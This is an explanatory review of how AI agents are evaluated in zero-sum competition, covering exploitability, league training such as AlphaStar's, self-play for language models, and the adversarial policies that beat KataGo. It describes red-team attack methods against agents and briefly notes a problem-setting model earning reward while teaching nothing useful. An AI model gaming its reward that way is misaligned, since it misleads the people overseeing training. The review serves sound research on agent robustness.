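# Evaluating AI agents in zero-sum competition with one another

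## What a score means when the opponents can change

An AI agent is a program that takes in a situation, chooses an action and receives a result, usually repeatedly. Examples include chess engines, trading programs and language models that bid in auctions. Developers commonly judge an agent by its score on a fixed test. This works fairly well when the result depends only on the agent. An arithmetic problem, for example, doesn't get harder or easier as more programs learn to solve it. In a competition, the result also depends on the opponent, which may play differently after seeing how the agent acts. This raises the question of how much of a gain on the fixed test remains once opponents respond, which has come up in board games, contests between language models and financial markets.

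The simplest setting for competition between agents is the zero-sum game, in which the payoffs always add up to the same total, so what one side wins the others lose. Chess, Go and two-player poker are examples. A policy, or strategy, is the rule an agent uses to choose its action in each situation, and it may involve chance. A static benchmark is a test whose tasks or opponents do not change in response to the agent. An adaptive opponent changes its policy after seeing or inferring how the agent plays.

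Game theory adds three more terms. The best response to an opponent's policy is whichever policy earns the most against it. A set of policies from which no player gains by changing alone is a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, John von Neumann proved in 1928, each side can guarantee itself a certain average payoff whatever the other does, and equilibrium play by both sides yields exactly that payoff, the value of the game. Exploitability is how much a policy loses, relative to this value, against its best response:

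exploitability of π = v − (the lowest average payoff to which any opponent can hold π)

Here π is the policy and v is the value of the game. For a set of policies, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a matching definition, the average across players of what each could gain by switching to a best response. This average is zero if and only if the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

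### Rock-paper-scissors, worked through

Suppose a benchmark consists of one opponent that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win counts +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A program that always plays paper beats rock in half the rounds, draws in a quarter and loses to scissors in a quarter, so it averages 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25 a round. Always playing rock would average 0, and always playing scissors would average −0.25. Always playing paper is therefore the best response to this benchmark, meaning that no policy can average more on it. A program that plays all three with equal probability wins, draws and loses equally often against any opponent, so it averages 0.

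| Policy | Benchmark opponent | Copy of itself | Opponent that switches to scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | +0.25 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Uniform random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The benchmark ranks always playing paper highest. Exploitability, where lower is better, reverses the order. An intermediate policy that plays paper with probability p and otherwise chooses uniformly at random scores 0.25p on the benchmark and −p against an opponent who answers with scissors. Any gain on the benchmark therefore brings a loss four times as large against the opponent who adapts.

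Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) argue in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* that neither exploitability nor a benchmark score is enough alone. Uniform random play averages zero against any opponent, so it can't be exploited, but it also gains nothing from weak opponents and is not much use in a tournament. They collected 43 programs from competitions of the early 2000s, many of which base their moves on the opponent's past moves, and ran matches of 1,000 rounds. A program that always played paper lost an average of 613.5 points a match against the collection, and 999.2 against the opponent it did worst against. Greenberg, the winner of the second competition, gained an average of 288 points a match and lost no more than about 4 to any program in the collection. It did both by predicting its opponent's moves from the history of play, which no fixed mixture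 of moves can do.

Greenberg's second figure is only a lower bound, because an opponent built to beat it might do better than any in the collection. Lanctot and colleagues trained eight new opponents against each program separately. Averaged over all the programs, the most successful of the eight won 420 points a match, compared with 316 for the most successful existing opponent.

In larger games the worst case is much harder to find. *DeepStack* (2017), a paper on a poker program, compares two earlier programs, Act1 and Slumbot. They were statistically level in direct play, within 0.02 of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, but a method that searches for weaknesses found Act1 less exploitable by 1.3 big blinds per hand. An exact best response is out of reach in a game of that size, so *Approximate exploitability* (2020) trains a second program solely to beat the first and uses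 its winnings as the estimate. If the second program fails, either the first is sound or the second was not good enough, and it is impossible to tell which from the estimate alone.

A model can also know an equilibrium policy and fail to play it. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave six language models a variant of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match. In dozens of the replies Foster read, the model worked out the correct random mixture and then argued for a single action. Even when Foster told the models which unequal probabilities to use and let them reason first, they nearly always picked the more likely action. A random-number tool fixed this second failure almost completely, but some models often did not use it in the game itself.

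### Five ways a measured gain can disappear

A gain like the quarter-point from always playing paper can disappear because other agents copy or counter the strategy, because strategies beat one another in a cycle, because many agents choose the same action, or because the gain was noise from the start.

Opponents do the least damage when they copy the program. Two programs that always play paper draw every round, so the quarter-point lasts only while some opponent still plays too much rock. In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured something similar in a bargaining game where two agents divide books, hats and balls and both get nothing if they fail to agree. They trained a model against a frozen partner. It closed a deal in 89.7% of talks with that partner, 79.4% and 59.6% with two models it had not trained with, and 56.3% with a copy of itself. Bargaining isn't zero-sum, since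 both sides suffer from a breakdown, so the comparison with rock-paper-scissors is only an analogy. Still, a developer who had tested the model only with its training partner would not have seen the drop.

An opponent can turn an agent's gain into a loss by countering its strategy, as when a player switches to scissors against someone who favors paper. *Profit is the Red Team* (2026) tests agents against opponents that search for any tactic that raises their own profit, using only the results of play as feedback. These opponents exploited otherwise strong agents in four economic games. Once the researchers had distilled the exposed weaknesses into rules for the target's prompt, many of the attacks stopped working. Foster measured how much an opponent could gain from a model's predictability by choosing the opponent's best action from half of the model's replies and scoring it on the other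 half. Even when the models had the random-number tool, that opponent earned about 4 to 14 percent more than its equilibrium payoff against four of the six. Against the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the estimated gain was indistinguishable from zero. What an opponent learns from one copy of a model may also work against every other copy under similar prompts, so opponents have more to gain from studying a popular model than a rare one.

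Non-transitive results, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, are harder to notice because each comparison looks like progress. For example, a developer might replace a rock-paper-scissors program that always plays paper with one that always plays scissors, then one that always plays rock, then one that always plays paper again. Each version beats the previous one every time, but after three upgrades the developer is back to the original program.

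Crowding needs more than two players. Suppose a backtest (a test of a trading strategy on past prices) shows that an agent can sell a block of shares at 100 whenever a certain signal appears, and suppose each sale lowers the price by 1. An agent acting alone gets 100. Ten agents acting on the signal at the same moment get 95.5 on average, and the last gets 91. This happens whenever the agents reach the same conclusion at the same time, even if none of them has studied or imitated another.

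A uniform random player has a true score of zero against the benchmark opponent, but noise will typically move its average over 100 rounds about 0.08 away from zero. Among twenty such players, the luckiest will average about +0.15, more than half of what always playing paper earns by exploiting the opponent. Contests between language models therefore need many repetitions. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) matched ten models in five games and found that the share of differences it could detect levelled off only at around 150 repetitions of each match. It reports that in question-and-answer tests, about five repetitions are enough to make estimates considerably steadier.

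This problem is different from contamination of test data, the more familiar worry about benchmarks. Contamination means that a model has trained on some of the test questions, so its score overstates what it can do. Testing the model on new questions of the same kind reveals the problem. New rounds would reveal nothing about always paper, which would still earn its +0.25 from the benchmark opponent over a million of them, because the gain is real and the opponent is still there. Noise is also a measurement error, but more repetition reduces it, and keeping the questions secret has no effect on it.

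### In what sense trading is zero-sum

A stock market can make all its investors richer at once, because companies earn profits and grow, but the contest to do better than the market is zero-sum. "The Arithmetic of Active Management", a 1991 paper by the economist William Sharpe, explains why. A passive investor holds every security in proportion to its weight in the market, and every other investor is active. Before costs, passive investors earn the market return. The market return is also the average over all the money invested, so the active money must earn the same return on average. If the market rises 10% and the active money is split equally between two funds, one of which earns 14%, the other must earn 6%. Both funds gain, but relative to the market their results are +4 and −4 percentage points. Active investors also pay more for research and trading, so after costs their average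 return is lower than that of passive investors.

Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, objects that this holds only for a fixed set of securities over a single period. Companies issue and buy back shares, and index publishers add and remove firms, so even passive investors have to trade. When a share joins an index, index funds all buy it and push up the price, and active investors who already own it can sell to them. Active investors as a group can then beat passive ones before costs. Pedersen is a principal at AQR, an investment firm, and discloses this. The correction is still sound as far as it goes, though Pedersen grants that how much it matters in practice is an empirical question. In the index example, the index funds that buy late lose as much as the active investors who sell to them gain.

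"Active" investors in Sharpe's sense include pension funds hedging their obligations and central banks managing a currency. Pedersen credits Sharpe with recognising this point, which matters more for judging a trading agent. Such investors may keep losing to skilled traders for a long time because they aren't trading for profit, so they are less likely to counter a strategy that gains at their expense. Other traders who want the same money can still copy the strategy and crowd the trade, which is one reason alpha, the return above what the market or the risk taken would have earned, tends to decay.

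### Fixed tests and contests between models

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) make a general case against relying on static benchmarks in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They write that a benchmark "is not an adaptive counterparty". They call AI development "solipsistic" when it treats the world as a fixed source of feedback, from training through to the final test, even though people, institutions and other programs will respond to the system once it is in use. Their main concern is cooperation in society. In their opening scenario, rival booking agents make phantom reservations until restaurants respond by overbooking. Their distinction between static and dynamic evaluations, however, is relevant to competition. An evaluation is static if its situations do not depend on the policy being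 tested, and dynamic if other parties update their own policies in response to that policy.

They also define a self-undermining family of policies, in which a small change that raises the score in training lowers the score in deployment. The part-time paper player fits this definition, since it gains 0.25 on the benchmark for every 1 it loses against the opponent who answers with scissors. The proof that this happens more widely rests on assumptions, chiefly that the others play best responses, that their responses hurt the agent, and that the responses are strong enough to outweigh the direct gain. In a two-player zero-sum game, the second assumption holds automatically because the opponent's improvement is the agent's loss, but no theorem guarantees that the response is strong enough.

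Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a very good agent couldn't predict how the others will adapt, because large deployments create situations with no precedent in the data, people react to predictions about themselves, and the combinations of possible responses soon become too numerous to compute. This argument fails for rock-paper-scissors, where uniform random play is safe against every adaptation and requires no forecast. It is stronger for larger games, and hard to dismiss for markets, where nobody can compute the worst case.

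The opposite case starts from a different fault of fixed tests, which is that models reach the top score. Alyahya, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSUMEVAL*, propose contests between models instead, which get harder as the opponents improve. *ZEROSUMEVAL* by Khan, Alyahya and colleagues (2025), the longer of two papers on the system, reports more than 7,000 simulations with thirteen models in seven games, including chess, poker and debate. In one game, a model sets a mathematics problem, proves that it can solve it, and wins if its opponent cannot. Setting a memorised problem should rarely win, because the opponent has probably memorised it too.

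The models of early 2025 were poor at setting problems, and their opponents answered wrongly less than 10% of the time. Current models may well do better, but the result shows that a contest of this kind is only as hard as its entrants can make it. The scores are also relative. In a zero-sum contest, the average over all entrants is always half the points, so rankings don't measure whether the field has improved. They also don't always separate the entrants. In Colonel Blotto, a game of dividing troops among battlefields, the ten models that Mammadli and colleagues tested all scored between 48.5 and 50.6 out of 100, although they ranged from 3 to 70 billion parameters.

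ZeroSumEval's ratings come from a statistical model closely related to the Elo ratings used in chess. The model assumes that each pair of players has a fixed chance of winning, which Khan and colleagues defend by arguing that a language model's weights, and so its skill, do not change. The opponents respond to moves within a game, but none of them revises its policy after meeting a particular rival. By Trivedi and colleagues' definition, a tournament between frozen models is therefore still largely a static evaluation. It addresses the complaint that tests become too easy, but does not show how well the winner would do against an opponent that had prepared for it.

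## StarCraft: training against a league of opponents

The simplest way to give an agent an opponent that keeps improving is to have it play itself. In self-play, both sides of each game use the same policy or recent copies of it, so the opponent gets stronger whenever the agent does. TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way in the 1990s, and AlphaZero later learned chess and Go the same way.

In a non-transitive game, though, the agent can keep returning to earlier strategies, like the developer upgrading a rock-paper-scissors program, because it forgets how to beat them. Suppose the first version of an agent for a war game attacks early. The second builds defences first and beats it. The third trains only against copies of the second, so it never meets an early attack. It spends nothing on defence, grows faster and beats the second. A neural network tends to lose skills that its training games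 no longer reward, and none of the third version's games reward defending. A fourth version that attacks early will therefore beat the third.

### Agents that only know their training partners

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured a related failure, in which agents that learn together come to depend on each other's habits. They used reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to reward, to train pairs of agents in laser tag. In this game an agent scores a point by hitting the other twice with a light beam. They repeated the training several times, changing only the random seed, and then paired player 1 from one run with player 2 from another. They call the test joint-policy correlation. If D is the average reward of pairs that trained together and O the average of pairs from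 different runs, the proportional loss is

(D − O) / D

On the smallest map, where the agents could see almost everything, agents scored 30.44 with partners from the same run and 20.03 with partners from different runs, a loss of 34.2%. On two larger maps, the losses were 62.5% and 71.7%. There was almost no loss in two other games, one about collecting apples and one about reaching a destination, presumably because the agents had little need to coordinate.

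The reward is the total for both players. A tagged agent doesn't lose a point, so laser tag is not zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, this total would never change. The test shows that the agents had overfitted to their partners, but not how much a rival could exploit them.

As a remedy, Lanctot and colleagues proposed an algorithm called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO:

1. Start with one policy for each player, such as random play.
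2. Play every combination of the players' policies and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. From the table, compute a meta-strategy for each player, meaning a probability for each policy in that player's set.
4. Train a new policy for each player against opponents drawn from the other side's meta-strategy. These opponents are frozen, so ordinary reinforcement learning can find an approximate best response.
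5. Add the new policies to the sets, play the missing combinations and return to step 3.

The result depends heavily on the weights chosen in step 3. If the newest policy gets all the weight, the algorithm cycles. In rock-paper-scissors, starting from always rock, it adds paper, then scissors, then rock again. Equal weights give fictitious play, a method from 1951. Weights from a Nash equilibrium of the table give the double oracle method, from 2003. In rock-paper-scissors, this method also adds paper and then scissors, but it stops there because the table's equilibrium is now uniform random play, which no new policy can beat.

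Lanctot and colleagues worried that equilibrium weights would leave the agent unprepared for policies outside the equilibrium, so they gave every policy some minimum probability. They also tested a faster approximation that trains a fixed number of levels in parallel. The approximation cut the losses in laser tag to 5.5%, 8.2% and 15.0%. On the map with the worst losses, the average score rose from 5.71 to 15.90 for agents from different runs and fell from 20.15 to 18.72 for agents from the same run. In a small version of poker, PSRO and its approximation won more from fixed opponents than a neural form of fictitious play did, but fictitious play ended up less exploitable.

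### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) introduced the best-known system of this kind, a program that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II. Two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings while seeing only part of the map. Each plays one of three races, which have different units and need different strategies.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, gives the technical account of AlphaStar. The researchers first trained networks to imitate players in 971,000 recorded human games, which alone placed AlphaStar above 84% of ranked players. The networks then entered a league of learning agents and frozen copies of their earlier versions. Twelve agents trained simultaneously for 44 days, producing almost 900 frozen copies.

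| Type of agent | Number | Opponents in training | Reset to the imitation-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players; 15% past main exploiters and main players it can no longer beat | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, with some games against their past versions while it wins less than 20% | Whenever a copy joins the league |
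| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | With 25% probability when a copy joins |

The main agents are meant for use against people. A main exploiter looks for weaknesses in the current main agents, and its strategy doesn't have to work against other opponents. Once a frozen copy of it is in the league, the main agents have to learn to counter it. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat.

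Fictitious play would choose among past players equally, which wastes games on opponents the agent already beats every time. A main agent instead usually chooses a past opponent B with probability proportional to

(1 − P(agent beats B))^p

where p controls how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. If p is 2, the agent meets an opponent it beats half the time about six times as often as one it beats 80% of the time, and never meets one it always beats.

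Vinyals and colleagues removed parts of the league to see what each part contributed. They measured the main agents by Elo rating, which predicts the chance of winning. They measured the whole league by how well it performs against another population when each side chooses its best mixture of players.

| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
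| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

On the usual Elo scale, the gap between the first and last rows means the stronger agent would win about 84% of games. A second comparison shows forgetting directly. Plain self-play and self-play mixed with games against past players reached almost the same Elo, 1,519 and 1,540. But plain self-play's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the mixture. These were shorter experiments on one map, with one race, so the exact figures may not carry over to the full system.

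The final agents reached Grandmaster level against people with all three races, placing them above 99.8% of ranked players. They played on the official matchmaking system under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study them. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games do not directly measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

### Whether stronger agents outgrow cycles

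Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that agents need the league less as they improve. They picture all the strategies in a game stacked by overall strength, with the width at each height showing how much the strategies there beat one another in circles. They claim that for games people like to play, the stack looks like a spinning top. It is narrow at the bottom, where a few strategies lose to everything, widest at middling skill, and narrow again near the top, where a player's style matters less than its skill.

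The proof that long cycles exist treats the opening moves as a code. In Go, each player can arrange stones on its own half of the board in at least 2^1000 ways before the result is settled. Each arrangement stands for a number that identifies a strategy. Every strategy plays its own number, reads its opponent's, and then wins or loses on purpose according to a table agreed in advance. If the table has each strategy beat the next and the last beat the first, the result is a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Nobody trying to win would play like this, so the proof shows that very long cycles are possible but gives little evidence of how often training runs into them.

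The claim that the top narrows rests mainly on experiments. For most of their games, Czarnecki and colleagues generated around 1,000 search programs of varying strength and played them against one another. They found an equilibrium of the results, set aside the programs in it as the top cluster, and repeated the process with the remaining programs. The clusters were largest in the middle, except in Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing troops, where they kept growing towards the top.

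*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) and *JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in records of human games, the second in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Both counted cycles of three. Every member of a cycle must lose to another member, so a player that beats nearly everyone can belong to very few cycles. Part of the shape therefore follows from arithmetic when strength is measured by win rate. The clusters are better evidence because, as Blotto shows, they don't have to shrink.

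If the hypothesis is right, a population has to cover the styles of play around the agent's current level, and it needs fewer opponents as the agent gets stronger. In simulated training, small populations cycled, but populations above a critical size converged on the best strategies in nearly all the tested games that people play. Imitating people or adding search would also help, by starting the agent at a higher level. This may be why self-play alone produced such strong players in chess and Go.

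An agent that does well on average can still have a particular weakness that opponents can exploit, as superhuman Go programs did. Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, can also persist among the best agents. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained leagues of agents for Exploding Kittens, a card game with a lot of luck, and found that 15% of the trios among the top 20 agents formed such cycles. If coin tosses decided every pairing, the figure would be 25%. Some of these cycles may well be due to chance, since luck keeps many pairings close, but the top agents were far from a strict ranking in which each beats all those below it.

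The choice of training opponents also mattered. Agents trained with a recipe that kept fixed outside opponents were the hardest for a random player, a rule-based program and two language models to beat. But in a playoff among the trained agents, their average rank was 17.7 out of 20.

### Self-play without a league

Research since 2025 has questioned whether agents need to train against a population of opponents, the older approach used in AlphaStar's league and PSRO. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) compared seven algorithms in five games with hidden information, including Liar's Dice and tic-tac-toe with concealed moves. The games were small enough to compute exploitability exactly. Over 7,000 training runs, neither PSRO nor neural fictitious play did better than carefully tuned policy-gradient methods, and PSRO mostly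 did far worse. These policy-gradient methods play the current policy against itself and shift probability towards actions that lead to wins.

These methods avoid the usual problem with self-play by limiting how far each update moves the policy and rewarding it for staying somewhat random. In rock-paper-scissors, the reward for randomness pulls play towards equal probabilities, so the policy can spiral in to the equilibrium instead of circling forever. Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of their five games resemble one another, that they tested only the original version of PSRO, and that longer training might have changed the methods' ranking. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has since reported exploitability more than 15% lower than that of several such policy-gradient methods.

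The approach also works in much larger games. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky et al., 2025) used it to build Ataraxos, a program for Stratego, a board game in which each side hides the identity of its 40 pieces. Training cost a few thousand dollars. Unlike the opponents in AlphaStar's anonymous games, Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, had 20 games over three weeks to find weaknesses in a program that he knew would not adapt to him, and he earned extra money for each win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. The series was short and involved only one opponent, but it is much closer to a test against an adaptive opponent than a ladder rating is.

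*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for an online war game that trained only against its current self, for seven days on four graphics processors. It came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial. The player the community regards as the best of all time won 67 of 256 games against the same frozen agent.

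For play against people, Straka and colleagues used a moving average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand training updates. They suggest that the averaged network retains how to play against opponents that the newest version no longer faces, and so could replace a library of past players while needing fewer resources. From early in training onwards, it was rated on average 65 Elo points above the newest version, though the lead had shrunk to 32 by the end. None of these three projects repeated the StarCraft experiment, so it is unclear whether AlphaStar needed its league or only better-tuned self-play.

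### Language models that train on games

Researchers now use self-play to train language models too, often to improve their general reasoning. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a single model played both sides of tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker game and a simple negotiation. This training raised the average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%. Imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model raised it to only 39.7%.

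Training was unstable at first because both sides shared one network and one side's reward was the other's loss, so the updates pushed the network in opposite directions. Without a correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing. Liu and colleagues fixed this by comparing each result with the average for the same game and side, so that the model got no credit for advantages such as moving first.

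Liu and colleagues also trained a model against a fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. Its win rate against that opponent rose from 0 to 62.5%, but its gains on other tests levelled off, which they attribute to the model exploiting the opponent's habits. The self-play model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. They take these steady figures as a sign of continued learning, but a model cycling through strategies without improving overall could produce them too. The benchmark gains are stronger evidence of learning. In games against a different fixed opponent, the self-play model averaged 59.5%, barely more than the 57.6% of an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

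*GameSmith* (2026) expands the three games to 336 variants, most of them from new games written by a language model and checked automatically. Training the small model to imitate a larger one playing these games raised its average over 13 benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5, and self-play then added only 2.4 points. Transfer to the benchmarks improved as the number of game families grew.

Success against one opponent is still weak evidence of success against another. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), a model trained through self-play as hider and seeker gained about 27 points a match against a simple rule that repeats winning moves and switches after losses, but lost 10 to 12 points a match against GPT-5.4. Its results also rose and fell from one saved version to the next.

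In many other projects, one model sets problems and another solves them, with no fixed rules for what makes a good problem. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a clever enough problem-setter can then earn its reward while teaching the solver nothing useful, for instance by sticking to one narrow kind of problem. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes how methods that require variety only within each batch let the problem-setter return to old kinds of question in later rounds, which resembles the cycles in games.

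Some of this work has gone back to populations. *PopuLoRA* (2026) trains groups of teachers and students as small sets of extra weights on one shared model, so a population takes much less storage. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) keeps the PSRO loop but has a language model write each new policy as a program. If the model is shown only the opponents with weight in the current equilibrium, that may be just the newest one, and the resulting program may be brittle against the rest. It is not yet clear how best to choose the opponents. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) tried four schedules for models competing on mathematics problems and got final scores between 0.861 and 0.878, against 0.857 for a model trained alone. Moving gradually to harder opponents did best, but the runs differed in length, so the ranking could easily change.

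## Go: how superhuman programs were beaten by a weak opponent

Researchers can test a finished agent by freezing it and training an opponent solely to beat it, much as AlphaStar's main exploiters tested its main agents. Such an opponent is usually called an adversarial policy. Its results show how badly the agent can do, which may have little relation to the agent's average performance.

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tried this on simulated robots in four zero-sum contests. The victims (the agents under attack) had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. The attackers trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many. The attackers could see how the victim acted in any situation they created, but not the inside of its network. Because the victims no longer learned, ordinary reinforcement learning was enough to train the attackers, as in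 PSRO.

In one contest, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. A normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of attempts. The adversarial blocker stayed on the ground in a contorted position and won 86% of the time, because the runner fell over without being touched. Gleave and colleagues then blindfolded the runner by replacing its view of the blocker with a fixed, typical position. The blindfolded runner beat the same adversarial blocker 99% of the time, although it lost more often to the normal blocker. The runner had therefore been falling because it saw the adversarial blocker. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time, so strange behaviour alone did not have this effect.

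The method did not work everywhere. In sumo wrestling, where falling over loses the bout, the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of bouts, but the attacker did worse than normal opponents against two other victims. The method also did poorly in sumo between four-legged robots, whose bodies give the opponent fewer measurements to observe. Retraining the runner against its attacker cut the attacker's win rate to about 10%, but a new attacker trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first had originally, this time by tripping the runner.

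These robots may have been easy to confuse just because they were clumsy by human standards. Superhuman Go programs were a harder test.

### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture each other's stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. KataGo is the strongest Go program available to the public. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches possible continuations. Search is usually measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

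Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, could run KataGo's network on any position they liked but gave the attacker no access to its weights. They trained the attacker as follows:

1. Start with a random network and play against a frozen early version of KataGo that does no search.
2. Learn only from the attacker's own moves, so that it learns to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
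3. When searching ahead, use KataGo's network, not the attacker's own, to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Once the attacker wins often enough, switch to a later version of KataGo, and eventually to one that searches more.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, but it worked only when KataGo did little or no search. When Wang and colleagues added a rule restricting when KataGo may pass, the attacker lost every game.

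They then trained a second attacker against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It also beat the original, unpatched KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. More search clearly helps, but the last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance. In five positions from games KataGo had lost, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

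The attacker wins by luring KataGo into building a loop. It places a small group of stones that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join up in a ring. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring and captures all of it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A human anywhere near KataGo's usual level would easily save the stones.

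Such rings are rare in normal games, so programs get little practice with them in self-play. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the ring was the problem by changing the colour of one stone to break it. The change hardly affected the real state of the game, but many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the two positions completely differently.

### What a rating would miss

The attacker is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It played more than 2,300 games on KGS, a public Go server, and was ranked around 17 kyu, about the level of a novice. It may have lost some of these games because it predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human players would have helped much.

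An Elo rating would therefore badly mispredict the attacker's results against KataGo. The attacker won 973 of 1,000 games. Wang and colleagues estimate that a version of AlphaZero at roughly the level of a top professional is about 2,100 Elo points above GNU Go, an older program ranked around 10 or 11 kyu. The attacker ranks below GNU Go, and KataGo at 4,096 visits is stronger than a top professional, so the gap between them should be larger. Estimates over such large gaps are rough, but even a 2,100-point gap predicts that the weaker player wins less than one game in 100,000.

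These wins also give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. Two perfect players who took each colour equally often would each win half their games, so the value of the game is 50%. KataGo won 2.7%, so its exploitability is at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the attacker's game records and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then on the Go server KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. Pelrine also won when the program started with nine extra stones, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. The online essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* concluded from results like these that strong human players beat the strongest programs.

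Humans still can't compete with the best Go programs on even terms in ordinary play. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes a match in which Shin, the world's strongest professional, received a two-stone handicap and extra time for this reason. He won 2–1, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026), with five hours for the deciding game against KataGo's 20 seconds a move. KataGo therefore counts as superhuman only against opponents who don't know its weakness.

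The attack also fits poorly with the spinning-top picture of Czarnecki and colleagues, in which cycles become less important near the highest skill levels. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats human novices, and human novices beat the attacker, so this cycle spans nearly the whole range of skill. The search programs that Czarnecki and colleagues sampled were very unlikely to include an opponent built to exploit one program's blind spot.

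### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-picked positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using about half as much compute as its original training. The retrained attacker won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

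In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested two defences of their own, as well as later KataGo networks that had received more than twice as much of this defensive training. They trained new attackers against each.

| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
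| Attack positions, December 2023 network | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Different network architecture | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones in a spot where it would then have to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids this. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network's input marks the moves that the rule forbids. The attack became less effective as KataGo searched more.

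FAR.AI, the research group behind the work, reports in *Beyond the Board* that the ring attack also weakened as the December 2023 network searched more, winning 27% of games at 65,536 visits. KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to its training, but another attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at the same search level. The extra positions had therefore not solved the problem, though the higher win rate doesn't show that the later network was weaker, because the attackers differed.

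For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training the victim against it, much as a league does with exploiters. In each round, the victim played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. After nine rounds, it lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against, but the ninth attacker, which it had not yet trained against, beat it 42% of the time at 65,536 visits. That attacker was trained with about a quarter of the victim's total training compute.

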